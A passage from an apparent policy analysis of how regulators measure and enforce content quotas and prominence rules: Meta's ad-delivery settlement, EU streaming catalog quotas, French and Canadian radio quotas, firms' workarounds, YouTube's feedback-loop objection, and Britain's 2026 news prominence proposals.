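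The 78.9% figure depends on that assumption about housing ads and describes what the terms permit. Nobody has shown that Meta did this. The compliance figures are slight evidence that it didn't, since coverage on race was 85.5% for ads with more than 1,000 impressions and 83.8% for the broader group that includes smaller ads. But those figures do not separate a campaign with 2,000 impressions from one with 2 million. Setting separate targets for different campaign sizes, as Imana and colleagues propose, would show whether Meta did this.

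The remaining gap is leveling down, which means achieving equality by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. Suppose the eligible ratios are again 50% each, and an ad gets 1,400 impressions among women and 600 among men, a variance of 20%. Meta could eliminate the variance by cutting the women's impressions to 600, without showing the ad to any more men, because the settlement does not require total impressions to stay the same.

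Something like this happened in the test of the hair product ad. In four of its six pairs, the ad reached fewer people in both groups when the system was on. In a fifth, reach fell substantially in one group and did not rise by as much in the other. Six pairs for one deliberately skewed ad can't establish how common the problem is, but the fall in average reach across all 36 pairs suggests that it is not limited to hair products.

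A rise in cost alone does not make the system a mistake. Users in an underserved group may be more expensive to reach because more advertisers want them, so equal access would cost something under almost any method. The dispute is over how large that cost has to be and who should pay it. In the current design, advertisers reach fewer people for the same money. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could share the cost, or guarantee that an ad gets at least as many impressions as it would have without the system.

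### Splitting the budget

The researchers compared Meta's system with a much simpler method. They divided a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns for Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Then they ran a single $20 ad with Meta's system turned on. In 36 comparisons using the same six ads, the divided budget usually reached more people in every group, at a lower cost per person.

This is good evidence that Meta's system is not the cheapest way to spread a small ad across these groups, but weaker evidence that Meta could simply adopt the alternative. Equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions, and the number of campaigns multiplies with each added trait. For example, adding six age bands would turn four campaigns into 24.

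Landlords also can't do this themselves, because the settlement bars Meta from offering them targeting options based on protected traits. Meta would have to divide the audience for them. Imana and colleagues suggest that it could use the race estimates it already makes, but it currently uses those only to calculate group totals. To split a budget, Meta would have to sort individual users by estimated race before deciding which campaign could reach them. Civil rights groups and regulators might accept that for the sake of wider access, but it is a bigger step than such a simple method suggests.

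Meta's general position is that experts have not agreed on what fairness in advertising requires and that it could not wait for them to agree. Austin adds that the company planned to extend the system to housing and employment ads in Canada in October 2023.

### The end of court oversight

The court's oversight was due to end on June 27, 2026. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced whether it did.

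Official updates had stopped well before then. In December 2025, the Justice Department's page on the case listed only five reports by Guidehouse, the latest from October 2024 and revised in December 2024. At the earlier pace, three more would have appeared by the end of October 2025. Meta may have kept reporting to the department without either of them publishing the results.

If oversight ended on schedule, the coverage targets stopped binding Meta the same day. Meta could keep the system running, and the Fair Housing Act still applies to its ads. But the Act sets no limit on variance, so a landlord or tenant would again have to show in court that a particular pattern of delivery was discriminatory.

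## Measuring compliance and effect

The Meta settlement set targets for impressions, and a reviewer could check whether Meta met them by repeating its calculations. Laws about film, music and news have more distant aims. A service has to carry a Danish series before it can feature it on its home page, and many people will watch it only if they notice it there. The legislature hopes the viewing will do some good, such as sustaining Danish culture. Regulators have fairly good figures on availability, some on placement and viewing, and very few on impressions or public benefit.

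### What a catalog share counts

The European share of a catalog depends on what counts as one work. The EU guidelines count each film and each season of a series as one work, but national authorities may give extra weight to expensive productions such as high-end drama, according to the European Commission's *Detailed reporting on the application of Articles 13, 16 and 17* (2024).

Suppose a service has 800 films, 280 of them European, and 200 seasons of television, 40 of them European. The European seasons have 8 episodes each and belong to 25 series. The other seasons have 16 episodes each and belong to 40 series. Every film lasts two hours and every episode 45 minutes.

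| Unit | European | Total | European share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films and whole series | 305 | 865 | 35% |
| Films and seasons (the EU method) | 320 | 1,000 | 32% |
| Hours | 800 | 3,760 | 21% |
| Films and episodes | 600 | 3,680 | 16% |

The service meets the 30% quota under the official method, which counts seasons, but would fall well short if regulators counted hours. Counting seasons gives a short Danish drama the same weight as a long American one, which helps countries that make short series. Counting hours is a closer measure of how much there is to watch.

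Real catalogs differ in the same direction. *Film and TV content in TVOD, SVOD and FOD catalogues* (Grece, 2025), written for the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body, examined rental, subscription and free services in 25 EU countries. In June 2025, European works made up 34% of the films but only 25% of the television seasons, and 32% overall. Films were 85% of all catalog entries, so the official method mostly measures films.

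The 32% figure counts a film once for each catalog it appears in. If each work counts only once, the European share rises to 46%, because the average EU work appears in about 8 catalogs and the average American one in about 19, by Grece's figures. The 46% describes what exists somewhere online, while the 32% is closer to what a viewer can choose from.

The measured share also depends on how "European" is defined. Grece assigns each work to its first country of production. A study for the Commission counted any co-production with at least one European company as European, and found a share of 35% in February 2023. The Observatory's figure for September 2022 was 32%. The samples also differed, so the definition may not explain the whole gap. Neither method applies the directive's test, which would require staffing and financing details for every title.

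In music, such differences can be large. *Do Recommender Systems Promote Local Music?* (Matrosova, Louail and colleagues, 2024) examined what 10,000 French users of the streaming service Deezer played in March 2019. French artists accounted for 34% of labeled streams based on Deezer's data on artists' countries of origin, and 50% based on its data on where artists were mainly active. About a quarter of streams had no label, and treating those as foreign lowers the figures to 26% and 38%. The same listening could therefore pass or fail a 30% quota, depending on which data is used and how unlabeled streams are counted.

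### How European catalogs compare with the quota

EU governments have to report to the Commission on their services' catalogs. On average, they reported a European share of 64% for 2021, almost twice what the independent study found. But they supplied figures for only 533 of the 1,444 non-exempt services, and those 533 tended to be small and local. Four countries had no system for monitoring streaming services.

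Individual catalogs also vary widely around the average. In *Promotion of European works*, Grece and Tran sorted 1,172 catalogs by their European share in February 2025, and 534 were at or below 30%. These are not necessarily all breaches, since small and specialized services can get exemptions and the Observatory's definition of European works differs from the legal one. Global services averaged 29%. In the Commission's 2023 data, Disney+ had a European share of 12% in Italy and Ireland, while Amazon had over 53% in Italy and 28% in Ireland.

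The European share of a catalog can also include very little from the viewer's own country. Works from EU countries, and so not British ones, made up 36% of entries in French catalogs in 2025, and two-thirds of those were French. In Malta, EU works made up 10% of entries, and the Maltese share of those rounded to zero. The same directive applies in both countries, but France has a large film industry.

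### From the catalog to the home page

Advanced Television's *Study*, an undated trade press article about an older Observatory study, reports that services selling films one at a time promoted 1–2% of their catalogs on their home pages. Ten films received about 40% of all promotion, and EU works received 31%, close to their share of the catalogs. This suggests that those services did not hide European films, but it is weak evidence about subscription services, whose menus are more personalized.

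For the Commission's study, researchers used "mystery shopping", opening subscription services as a customer would, to check the four or five most popular in each of 15 countries. On average, 40% of services had a home page section for European or domestic works, and 49% let viewers filter by country or region. Netflix had a European section in 86% of the cases checked, and Disney+ and Mubi had none.

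Mubi's result shows the weakness of this measure. Among services present in several countries, Mubi had the highest European share, at 64% in Italy, so a viewer could hardly avoid European films there. A service with very few European films could still pass the test by putting a row of them at the bottom of the page. Seventeen governments reported on prominence, but too few covered all their services for the Commission to analyze the results. ERGA (2021), a group of European media regulators, had already found that national practice was fragmented.

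### What people watch

The latest viewing figures cover Netflix, Prime Video, Disney+ and HBO Max in nine EU countries from January to September 2024. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *TV and SVOD series get more viewing time on SVOD* (2025) reports that European works took 25% of viewing time, including 16% for works from EU countries. Informitv's *fiction dominates online video viewing* (2025) reports that American works took 61% and that Netflix accounted for 62% of the viewing in the sample, so the results largely reflect viewing on Netflix.

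It is tempting to compare the 25% with the 32% European share of catalogs and conclude that viewers avoid European works. Much of that gap comes from mixing films and series. Catalogs consist mostly of films, where the European share is higher, but people spend 78% of their viewing time on series. Within each category, Grece and Tran found almost no gap between catalogs in June 2024 and viewing that year:

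| Origin of works | Films: catalog | Films: viewing | Series: catalog | Series: viewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The viewer's own country | 7% | 11% | 3% | 8% |
| Other EU countries | 16% | 11% | 10% | 6% |
| Britain and the rest of Europe | 9% | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| All European works (rounded separately) | 32% | 32% | 23% | 24% |

People watch works from their own country more than the catalog share of those works would suggest, and works from other EU countries less. A service can meet a quota for European works entirely with works from other EU countries, which viewers tend to skip. This is awkward for a law with a cultural purpose, though someone who wants Europeans to see each other's films could take it as a reason to promote those films more strongly.

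The table cannot separate the effect of promotion from other causes. Services may promote domestic series heavily, or viewers may prefer series in their own language. A cinema release may also affect viewing. Films released in cinemas take a larger share of viewing than of catalogs, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Big screen successes draw 11 times more streaming viewing time*. About 60% of the European films in catalogs had been in EU cinemas, compared with 40% of other films, so European films may owe some of their viewing to earlier publicity.

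A few hits can also move the figures. Less than 0.1% of works accounted for about 14% of all viewing time, and European viewing is even more concentrated than viewing overall. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *30% of SVOD viewing time goes to content from the European Union* used the previous edition of the data and gave a higher figure for EU and British works together. But that edition came from a different data supplier, so the fall to 25% may not be real.

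### Inspecting a page that differs for every viewer

Checking what a streaming service displays prominently is harder than checking a newspaper's front page, because the service may build a different home page for each customer and rebuild it after every film. An inspector may therefore see a page unlike anyone else's.

The CRTC acknowledged in May 2026 that there is "no standardized, widely accepted methodology" for measuring availability and visibility. It suggested metrics that companies could use in the meantime. They could record how much Canadian content they carry throughout the year, count its impressions, and calculate its click-through rate (the share of impressions that lead to a click). They could also measure viewing time or how often people start watching, and set targets for these. Platforms that host other companies' apps could count downloads and tell those companies how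 viewers found them.

The click-through rate can fall while total clicks rise. Suppose a service shows Canadian films 100,000 times a day and gets 5,000 clicks, a rate of 5%. After a new rule, it shows them 300,000 times a day and gets 9,000 clicks. The rate falls to 3% because the films now reach less interested people, but more people choose them. A company that opposed the rule could cite the drop in the rate, while a producers' association could cite the rise in clicks.

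Someone also has to collect the figures. *Challenges and requirements for implementing due prominence* (2025), a study that the Flemish government commissioned, notes that regulators ask platforms to demonstrate prominence but have limited means of verifying the answers. There are four main sources of evidence:

| Source | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | What the system shows an account that behaves in a chosen way | How many real people see the same thing |
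| Data donated by users | What those users saw | Whether other users saw something similar |
| Totals supplied by the company | The average across all users, if the company counted correctly | Whether it did, and how many users saw nothing that qualified |
| A regulator's access to records | How exposure varied among users, and whether the company's totals are right | What users would have seen without the rule |

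*AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that operates a test account in the TikTok app on a phone. The program classifies each video by topic and mood from its description and soundtrack, likes or skips it, and learns which actions bring more of the chosen content. In one experiment, TikTok served the program's account twice as much negative mental health content as it served a control account. A regulator could use a similar program to test whether domestic films disappear from the menu of someone who keeps skipping them. But because the program creates its own viewing history, it cannot show how common that history is among real viewers.

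Studying real users avoids this problem if the researcher picks them at random. If one viewer in ten never sees a domestic film, a random panel of ten people will include no such viewers 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), while a panel of 44 will include none less than 1% of the time. These odds don't apply to volunteers, who select themselves. Matrosova and colleagues compared Deezer's records with a public dataset from Last.fm, a website that attracts keen music collectors. In Brazil, the share of local music was 2.5 times higher on Deezer. In France, the top ten songs on Deezer were mostly recent, and many were French rap, while the top ten on Last.fm were mostly older songs in English. Several of the researchers worked for Deezer, but they released the data so that others could check the comparison.

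Some regulators can already demand more than totals. In French-speaking Belgium, streaming services had to report how often people viewed or rented each work during a sample month. Spanish officials have made on-site inspections. Canada's Broadcasting Act lets the CRTC require audience data, except information that could identify an individual viewer. A company could still provide a useful check without identifying anyone, by reporting what percentage of its customers saw no Canadian film in a month.

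### Whether the rules change what people watch

Even perfect records would show only what happened under a rule. To find the rule's effect, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it. Suppose domestic viewing rises from 20% to 26% after a country adopts a quota, and from 21% to 25% in a similar country that does not. The second country's rise suggests that four of the six points would have come without the quota, so only two could be due to it.

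The European figures show little sign that the quota had a large effect on availability. The Observatory's average was 32% in both September 2022 and June 2025. The Commission's studies found 36% in 2021 and 35% in 2023. Nearly every country's share held steady or rose between those studies, so the average probably fell because the later one covered more services. A flat average could mean that the quota had no effect, since most countries were already above 30%, or that it stopped a decline.

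Although EU countries adopted the directive at different times, comparing those with and without catalog quotas is an unreliable way to measure the quotas' effect, because one country's quota can cover catalogs in another. In 2020 and 2021, 17 countries had quotas in force and ten did not. The 17 included the Netherlands, whose rules govern Netflix's catalogs across the EU, so Irish viewers could get a catalog covered by Dutch law before Ireland had its own quota. A study that treated Ireland as a country without the rule would underestimate the rule's effect.

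An undated cross-country analysis by Nesta, a British innovation foundation, found that domestic music generally had a smaller share of consumption online than offline. The difference was considerable in France and Canada, which have radio quotas, and smaller in the United States and Britain. One possible explanation is that radio quotas lead people to hear more domestic music than they would choose themselves. But Nesta found no such difference in Australia and New Zealand, which also have airplay quotas. Online listeners may also have been younger, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of a quota.

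Even the direction of a streaming system's bias is uncertain. An earlier study of Last.fm found that one common method recommended less local music than people already played, while another recommended more. When Matrosova and colleagues repeated the test on that data and a second dataset, the size and sometimes the direction of the bias changed with the number of songs recommended and the data used for training. The tests used past listening records, so they did not affect what anyone played. But they suggest that a regulator should be wary of a single figure for how a system treats local music.

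The evidence on position has a similar weakness. Channels near the top of the British TV guide reached more people, but the top places belonged to the main public channels, which were popular for other reasons too. Australia's rule for new smart TVs may eventually allow a better test, because researchers could compare households that bought a television just before January 2026 with those that bought just after. They would have to account for manufacturers that changed their menus early, and for differences between people who buy in the December sales and other buyers.

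The most convincing evidence that ranking affects behavior comes from experiments that no law required. The Chinese sleep campaign raised use of the platform for weeks, while LinkedIn's re-ranking had no detectable effect on how many messages recruiters sent. The effect of greater exposure can therefore be large or very small, and results from short videos and job searches are a poor basis for predicting how much it would change viewing of a Danish film.

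A streaming service could measure much of a prominence rule's effect by withholding the required boost from a random 1% of its customers for a few months. In Canada, this would also be a good way for companies to measure the effect of their own efforts, as the CRTC asks. The regulator would have to permit the test, because the comparison group's menu might break the rule. The test would miss slower effects, such as producers making more films because they expect an audience.

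The Commission must submit an evaluation of the directive by December 19, 2026. *Evaluating the AVMSD* (Di Giovanni Bezzi, 2025) lists among the criteria effectiveness, meaning whether the directive has achieved its objectives. The catalog and viewing figures alone are not enough to determine whether it has.

### Knowledge and trust

The Commission's and the Observatory's figures don't measure anything beyond viewing, and neither do the metrics the CRTC suggests, so they provide no evidence on whether prominence rules make people better informed or more trusting.

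Surveys that compare viewers with non-viewers can mislead, because people who choose to watch a public broadcaster's news may already follow politics closely and would know more even if the broadcaster taught them nothing. Differences in trust are even harder to interpret, because people tend to watch news they already trust. Researchers could pay a randomly chosen group to watch public service news for a month and then test everyone's knowledge. That would show whether the news informs people who would not otherwise have watched it, but not whether a more prominent place on the screen would get them to watch.

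Even a real combined effect could be very hard to detect. Suppose a prominence rule leads 5% of the population to start watching public service news, and this raises the share of these new viewers who can answer a typical current affairs question by four percentage points. Across the whole population, the share rises by 0.2 points. If about half of people could already answer the question, a standard randomized comparison would need nearly a million people in each group to detect the change reliably.

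## How firms and creators adapt to the rules

Companies that have to meet a numerical target usually look for the cheapest way to do it. In most of the cases below, they did this legally, by supplying what the rule counted and saving money or effort on everything else. Regulators then changed what they counted.

### Quota quickies

In 1926 British studios made only 37 films, and British films accounted for less than 5% of screenings in the country's cinemas, according to Steve Chibnall's *Quota Quickies* (2007). The Cinematograph Films Act 1927 required distributors and cinemas to ensure that a certain share of the films they handled were British. The government wanted jobs in British studios. It also feared that Hollywood was Americanizing the young, as Interwar London's *The Love Test (1935)* (2021) explains.

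American studios distributed their own films in Britain, so they needed British films too. They had these made as cheaply as possible and did not want them to compete seriously with their prestige pictures. The British Film Institute's *10 great quota quickies* gives the budget as £1 per foot of film, or about £6,000 for a 67-minute film. The Act measured the quota in feet, so a bad thriller counted as much as a good one of the same length, and the studios economized on quality.

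Some historians think the quickies have given the Act an unfairly bad reputation. Sedgwick (1995), in *The British Film Industry and the Market for Feature Films in Britain*, calls the industry's recovery after 1927 remarkable and argues that within a decade it was seriously challenging Hollywood's share of the British market. The BFI says the quickies weren't all bad. Michael Powell, who later co-directed *The Red Shoes*, made 23 films in the early 1930s, though many are lost.

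This is a good defense of the Act as industrial policy but a less convincing defense of the quickies, since few of the films that competed with Hollywood were made for £1 a foot. Sound also arrived in these years and gave audiences a new reason to want British voices, so the recovery wasn't due to the Act alone.

Parliament tried to fix this with the Cinematograph Films Act 1938, which set a minimum labor cost for a film to count toward the quota and gave expensive films double or triple credit. This removed the reward for making the cheapest films, but war disrupted production the next year, so it is hard to tell how well the rule would have worked. Cost is also only another proxy, since an expensive film can be bad, but a studio that has spent a lot on a film at least has a reason to want people to see it.

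### Songs before breakfast

Since 1994, French law has required private radio stations to play a minimum share of songs in French or a regional language, generally 40%. Some had been playing as little as 5%, according to Provendier and Victory's *Mission « flash » sur les quotas de chansons francophones* (2019), a review for the French National Assembly.

The quota is a share of plays, and a play at 5 a.m. reaches few people. Suppose a station plays 240 songs during the day, each to 100,000 listeners, and 60 overnight, each to 5,000. If all the overnight songs are French, the station needs only 60 more French songs during the day to reach 40% of its 300 plays. French songs then get about 26% of the listening.

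French law applied its radio quota for French songs only during "significant listening hours", but some stations took advantage of the rules by playing sixty French songs in a row early in the morning. At the time, the regulator counted any play of at least a minute, so sixty extracts could fit into an hour. It later raised the minimum to two minutes, with an exception for shorter songs played in full, according to a document on the official site Vie publique. It also moved the start of the counting period on weekends from 6:30 to 8 a.m.

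CNM (2025), France's national music center, still used the two-minute minimum in its radio figures for 2024. The minimum makes the sixty-song trick much harder. There are no published figures on whether French songs gained listeners as a result, and a station can still favor the quieter hours between 6:30 a.m. and 10:30 p.m. A quota based on listening instead of plays would remove that option, but a station would not know whether it had complied until it saw the audience figures.

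Canada's Radio Regulations have long included a similar fix. Most commercial stations must meet the quota for Canadian popular songs both over the whole week and on weekdays between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. Canadians nicknamed the off-peak blocks of domestic songs "beaver hours", but the evidence of how common these blocks were is mostly anecdotal.

### Ten hits

A station can also meet a song quota by repeating the same few songs. A 2014 report for the French culture ministry found that most commercial stations filled most of their quota with about ten songs, and some filled 75% of it that way. They repeated French songs more often than foreign ones. Féron, a member of parliament, complained to the culture minister in *Question écrite n° 55287* that fifty titles had made up half of all plays of new French-language songs in 2013.

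The quota was meant to support new talent and variety as well as the language, but a count of plays does not measure how new the artists are or how varied the songs are. Stations understandably favored hits, because a hit keeps listeners, an unknown song may lose them, and both counted equally toward the quota.

Parliament changed how plays count toward the quota in 2016. If a station's ten most-played French songs make up more than half of its French plays, the excess no longer counts, according to the amendment text from the Assemblée nationale. Suppose a station plays 1,000 songs, 400 of them French, and 300 of those plays go to ten hits. Only 200 of the hits' plays count, so the station's official French share falls from 40% to 30%. To meet the quota, the station can play the hits less and other French songs more, or it can keep all 300 plays of the hits and raise its French total to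 467, of which 67 plays of the hits don't count and 400 plays do.

The results were fairly good. In a study of four major stations, the regulator found that the number of French-language titles played rose by between 23% and 46% and that very heavy rotation of French songs almost disappeared. Across all stations, 46 of the 100 most-played titles were French-language in the first half of 2019, up from 33 in 2015. A ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale also reports a strong increase on a panel of 42 stations. The popularity of French-language rap in these years would probably have put more French songs in the top 100 anyway, but it would not explain why stations stopped repeating their French hits so heavily, which the new rule penalized.

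But the limit does not apply to foreign songs, so stations could go on repeating foreign hits while playing French ones less. Only two French-language artists were in the top ten in early 2019, down from three in 2015. The difference is tiny, but Provendier and Victory doubted that the limit was entirely good for French-language artists. Some independent producers also objected that small labels often have no foreign songs to make up for the lost plays. Commercial stations unanimously opposed the limit, saying it would interfere with their programming and drive listeners away.

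Musicians adapted too. A song counts as French if more than half of its sung text is in French or a regional language, so a few extra words can determine whether it qualifies, and the review notes that some very famous artists know this. An artist counts as "new talent" until they have two gold records, but two established stars can count as new talent again when they record together. The review suggests this may explain some unexpected duets.

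One definition worked against the stations most willing to look for new music. A song became a "new production" only after three plays a week for two weeks in a row, so a station that played a new song twice and moved on to another got no credit for it as a new production. The review recommended defining newness by date alone. It also found that some stations had adapted in a more welcome way, by encouraging French-language recordings in genres where none had existed.

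### Changing the total

A company can meet a percentage quota by adding more of the required content or by reducing the total. French radio stations have been playing less music and airing more talk, especially at peak times. A station that cuts its music from fifteen songs an hour to ten can play four French songs instead of six and still be at 40%. Some people say the limit on repetition caused the shift to talk. Provendier and Victory thought competition and changing habits could explain it equally well, and asked for a proper study. They also suggested rewarding stations that commit to playing more music.

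Streaming services can raise the European share of their catalogs without giving viewers much that is new. They can delete non-European titles, or they can buy a batch of old European films that few people want.

No published study appears to show a service doing either for this reason, so catalog padding is a plausible risk more than a documented practice. Grece and Tran found that European works' share of viewing nearly equals their share of catalogs. This is mild evidence against padding, since unwanted titles should make the viewing share much smaller. However, a few big European hits could raise the viewing share enough to hide some padding.

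Regulators can write rules that make these tactics fail. A minimum number of titles stops a service from meeting a quota by deleting titles, and giving costly productions extra weight makes old films a poor way to comply. France requires services to invest part of their revenue in new production, a duty that doesn't depend on what is in the catalog. But a service can meet that requirement even if the resulting series is hard to find.

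### Separate rows

A service can respond to a visibility requirement by adding a row of domestic films far down the home page. If one visitor in ten scrolls that far, the other nine may never see a domestic film, but the service can still truthfully report that it has the row. Presence on the page is being used here as a proxy for visitors' attention.

The CRTC's May 2026 policy discourages such "Canada-specific silos" and favors placing Canadian content in ordinary rows and recommendations. It gives no figure for how few people open the separate rows, and streaming services don't publish one. The CRTC suggests counting impressions, which would reveal the problem because a row that nobody reaches produces none. But companies have not yet made their commitments, so there is no evidence on whether this approach works.

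One advantage of separate rows is that most people who open a Canadian row want something Canadian. Putting the same films in everyone's recommendations shows them to viewers who may not want them, and YouTube has argued that this would hurt the films' prospects.

### YouTube's feedback argument

The bill that became Canada's Online Streaming Act raised the possibility that the CRTC would require YouTube to promote Canadian videos. YouTube's *Brief presented to the Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage* predicts that this would backfire on the creators it was meant to help. The argument has five steps:

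1. A rule based on nationality puts videos in front of people who are not interested in them.
2. These people ignore the videos, stop watching early or click "dislike".
3. The system learns that the videos are irrelevant or poor.
4. It applies this lesson around the world, so the videos lose recommendations abroad.
5. Canadian creators lose income, because they get more than 90% of their watch time from other countries.

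PIAC (2022), a Canadian consumer group, made much the same prediction to the Senate. Unlike the other failures, this one doesn't require anyone to game the rule, because showing the videos changes the data the system learns from.

Recommendations that suit viewers poorly will probably put them off. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports an experiment in which Netflix improved its recommendations and people watched more. The improved recommendations replaced some blockbusters with moderately popular titles that suited the viewer better. Many domestic films are moderately popular, so a service with a quota can often find viewers who would like them. Poor matches become likely when the quota is larger than that audience, or when every viewer has to see the same share of domestic films.

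The system would probably learn from the bad reactions as well. Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PinEqualizer*, describe how the image-sharing site Pinterest decides which new items deserve more exposure. One of its formulas is

estimated appeal = (αN + e) / (N + n),

where α is the engagement rate that a model predicts from the item itself, N is the weight given to that prediction, n is the number of impressions so far, and e is the number of positive reactions.

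Suppose α is 5% and N is 1,000. An item gets 60 positive reactions from 1,000 well-chosen viewers, so its estimated appeal is (50 + 60) / 2,000 = 5.5%. A rule then causes 4,000 more impressions among people who don't much care for it, and 40 of them react positively. The estimate falls to (50 + 100) / 6,000 = 2.5%. Pinterest stops testing an item once even an optimistic estimate of its appeal is too low, so a fall like this could lead Pinterest to stop testing the item.

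That formula gives each item a single score for everyone, but a personalized system can do better. YouTube tells creators that it selects videos for the home page partly by how well they satisfied "similar viewers". If so, a skip by a Montréal teenager who hates folk music should do little harm to a folk song's chances with a folk fan in Brittany. On another help page, YouTube says that one unsuccessful experiment won't necessarily hold back a channel. These pages are meant to encourage people to keep uploading, so they may be too optimistic, but they are hard to reconcile with the warning to Parliament.

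A recommendation model can apply what it learns in one country to others. Gampa, Javadi and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Task Learning For Reduced Popularity Bias In Multi-Territory Video Recommendations*, explain why Amazon Prime Video prefers one global model for more than 200 territories to many separate ones. They added layers that learn only from a particular group of territories, and in tests on past data this improved predictions in most of the 16 large territories they examined. These layers would limit the damage from a Canadian quota but not prevent it, because the rest of the model still learns from all territories. The groups also followed geography, so if Canada shared a group with the United States, Canadian reactions could still affect a creator's chances in the most valuable foreign market.

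The 90% figure shows how much creators have to lose abroad, but it also means that most of the data about an established creator comes from abroad. If a video has a million foreign impressions with a 6% positive response, adding 20,000 Canadian impressions at 1% lowers the average only to 5.9%. The danger is greatest for a new video with no foreign audience yet, since the Canadian reactions may be the only data the system has.

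Nobody outside YouTube has tested the whole chain, but experiments with promoted videos suggest the opposite. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial by Google, which owns YouTube, on a very large short-video platform. For some users, the platform reserved slots for new and little-watched videos. The researchers divided both users and videos into separate groups so that promotion in one group would not affect results in the other. Once a video had received a certain number of positive reactions, it lost access to the reserved slots and competed normally. Over three months, about 50% more videos in the promoted group than in the comparison group passed each threshold for later success, from 10,000 to 10 million positive reactions.

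This is strong evidence that reserved exposure does not have to hurt a video's later chances. But the platform chose videos similar to those each user already watched, and a nationality rule does not require that similarity. The results also count the videos that succeeded, so some others may have done worse than they would have without the extra exposure.

The Chinese sleep campaign is closer to a mandate, because the platform promoted the clips for a public purpose. Feeds later shifted toward celebrity material, which suggests that feedback can help promoted content when viewers like it. Luo and colleagues found that the shares of other subjects also changed, although a boosted clip was at most one of about 400 videos in a user's daily feed. Games rose by nearly 4% relative to their usual share, while current affairs fell by 1.8% during the campaign and 1.3% afterward. A law that promotes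 popular domestic entertainment could unintentionally reduce how much news people see.

Recommenders can also favor some countries' creators over others without a mandate. In *Oh, Behave! Country Representation Dynamics Created by Feedback Loops*, Kowald (2024) simulated music recommenders that learn repeatedly from their own results. Most of them recommended a smaller share of local artists over time, and listeners in less represented countries such as Finland were the most affected. Simulated listeners may not behave like real ones, but YouTube's argument compares a mandate with a system that treats every country's creators fairly, and a system without a mandate may not do that.

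### Leaving mandated views out of the training data

Engineers could respond to YouTube's objection by retraining the model without the impressions that a law caused. They could label each one when it occurs and still count it for the compliance report.

Google has already done the parts of this separately. *Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (2023) describes a dedicated channel for new videos. Its count of videos that later succeeded left out interactions from that channel, so the platform could evidently distinguish those interactions from others. In another experiment, Su and colleagues kept two sets of viewing records separate and trained a different model on each. Neither experiment involved a legal quota, but together they suggest that exclusion is feasible. In the Pinterest example, exclusion would leave the item's estimated appeal at 5.5%.

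A service can easily label a mandated video that fills a reserved slot. Labeling is harder when the service adds a bonus to the video's score, because the video might have appeared anyway. The service would have to rank the list again without the bonus and label only the videos that no longer appear. The labels would also miss some indirect effects, such as when someone watches a mandated video and then searches for more by the same singer.

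Excluding mandated views from training also has a drawback, because the model cannot learn from a Canadian song that does unexpectedly well in its reserved slot. Su and colleagues found that a model trained on more exploratory data satisfied users better, and that its advantage grew over three months. A less drastic method is to make the model rely less on past popularity. Gudmundsson and colleagues did this by hiding items' past engagement figures at random during training, which made the model rely more on the content itself. A service could also keep the mandated views and label each one with the reason it occurred, so that the model could learn to treat a skip in a reserved slot as weaker evidence than a skip in an ordinary recommendation.

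## Who contests these rules and on what grounds

Disputes over film quotas are mostly about money and definitions. A prominence rule for news raises a more serious worry, because a government that influences which news people see also influences what they learn about the government. In June 2026 Britain proposed such a rule for social media. YouTube, newspapers, journalists and the US government objected, and most of their arguments apply to other ranking rules.

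### The British proposals

Britain's Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) published the plan on June 23 as a green paper, which invites comments before the government settles a policy. DCMS's *Watch this space* (2026) treats news separately from other public service programs.

| | News | Other public service content |
|---|---|---|
| Where | Social media, possibly video platforms | Video platforms such as YouTube |
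| Who would benefit | Public broadcasters, possibly national and local newspapers | Public broadcasters |
| Route | The government will explore legislation | Voluntary deals first |
| Main open question | Which providers are "trustworthy" | Which programs and platforms to cover |

The case for promoting news rests partly on the riots of summer 2024, which followed the fatal stabbing of three girls in Southport. Ofcom found that algorithmic recommendations were central to spreading misleading and divisive stories. DCMS points out that people who watch public service news tend to be better informed, though they may have been better informed already.

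For drama, children's programs and sport, the government has a "strong preference" for agreements between broadcasters and platforms. The BBC, for example, agreed in January 2026 to make programs specifically for YouTube. The government would consider legislation if such deals do not go far enough, but it has not defined what would be enough. The technology trade association CCIA (2026) warns that the prospect of a law may lead some parties to hold out for better terms. That prospect may equally push YouTube to offer more.

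The government also hasn't decided what prominence would mean in a personalized feed. DCMS's press release *Plans for prominence of trusted news sources on social media* gives the example of publishers being more likely to appear at the top when people search for news. That is a fairly modest change, since those people have asked for news. Inserting BBC reports into the feed of someone who came for cooking videos would be a much bigger one. The consultation also asked whether prominence should be permanent or limited to periods such as riots, and whether users should be able to switch it off.

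The government has not chosen its criteria for a trustworthy provider either. It suggests starting from the definition of "recognised news publisher" in the Online Safety Act 2023. That category includes broadcasters, as well as British-based publishers that mainly publish news by several contributors and have editorial control, a standards code and a complaints procedure. The government may also attach duties to prominence, such as stricter standards for using AI.

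The consultation closed on August 31. The industry body techUK (2026) notes that ministers left many major decisions to a later white paper and gave no timetable. The House of Commons held a one-hour debate in September, after which Whittingdale, in *Media Green Paper*, was still awaiting the government's further proposals. The government does not appear to have announced a decision on either kind of prominence by early December 2026.

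### Supporters and opponents

Ofcom had already recommended that platforms and broadcasters work together on prominence, and that the government consider legislation to support this. ITV's chief executive, Carolyn McCall, welcomed the green paper. The think tank Demos called prominence on social media a critical step, because platforms rank news without rules or transparency. The *Consultation response* (2026) from Bectu, a union of film and television workers, broadly agrees with the paper as a whole. Prolific North headlined its report on the broadcasters' first reaction *Qualified support as UK public service broadcasters respond* (2026).

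The BBC's support was qualified. It told the government that it favors better access to trusted news but suggested extending existing laws, such as the competition rules for large digital companies, according to Tobitt (2026) in *US issues ‘censorship’ warning over UK plan to boost ‘public service’ news*.

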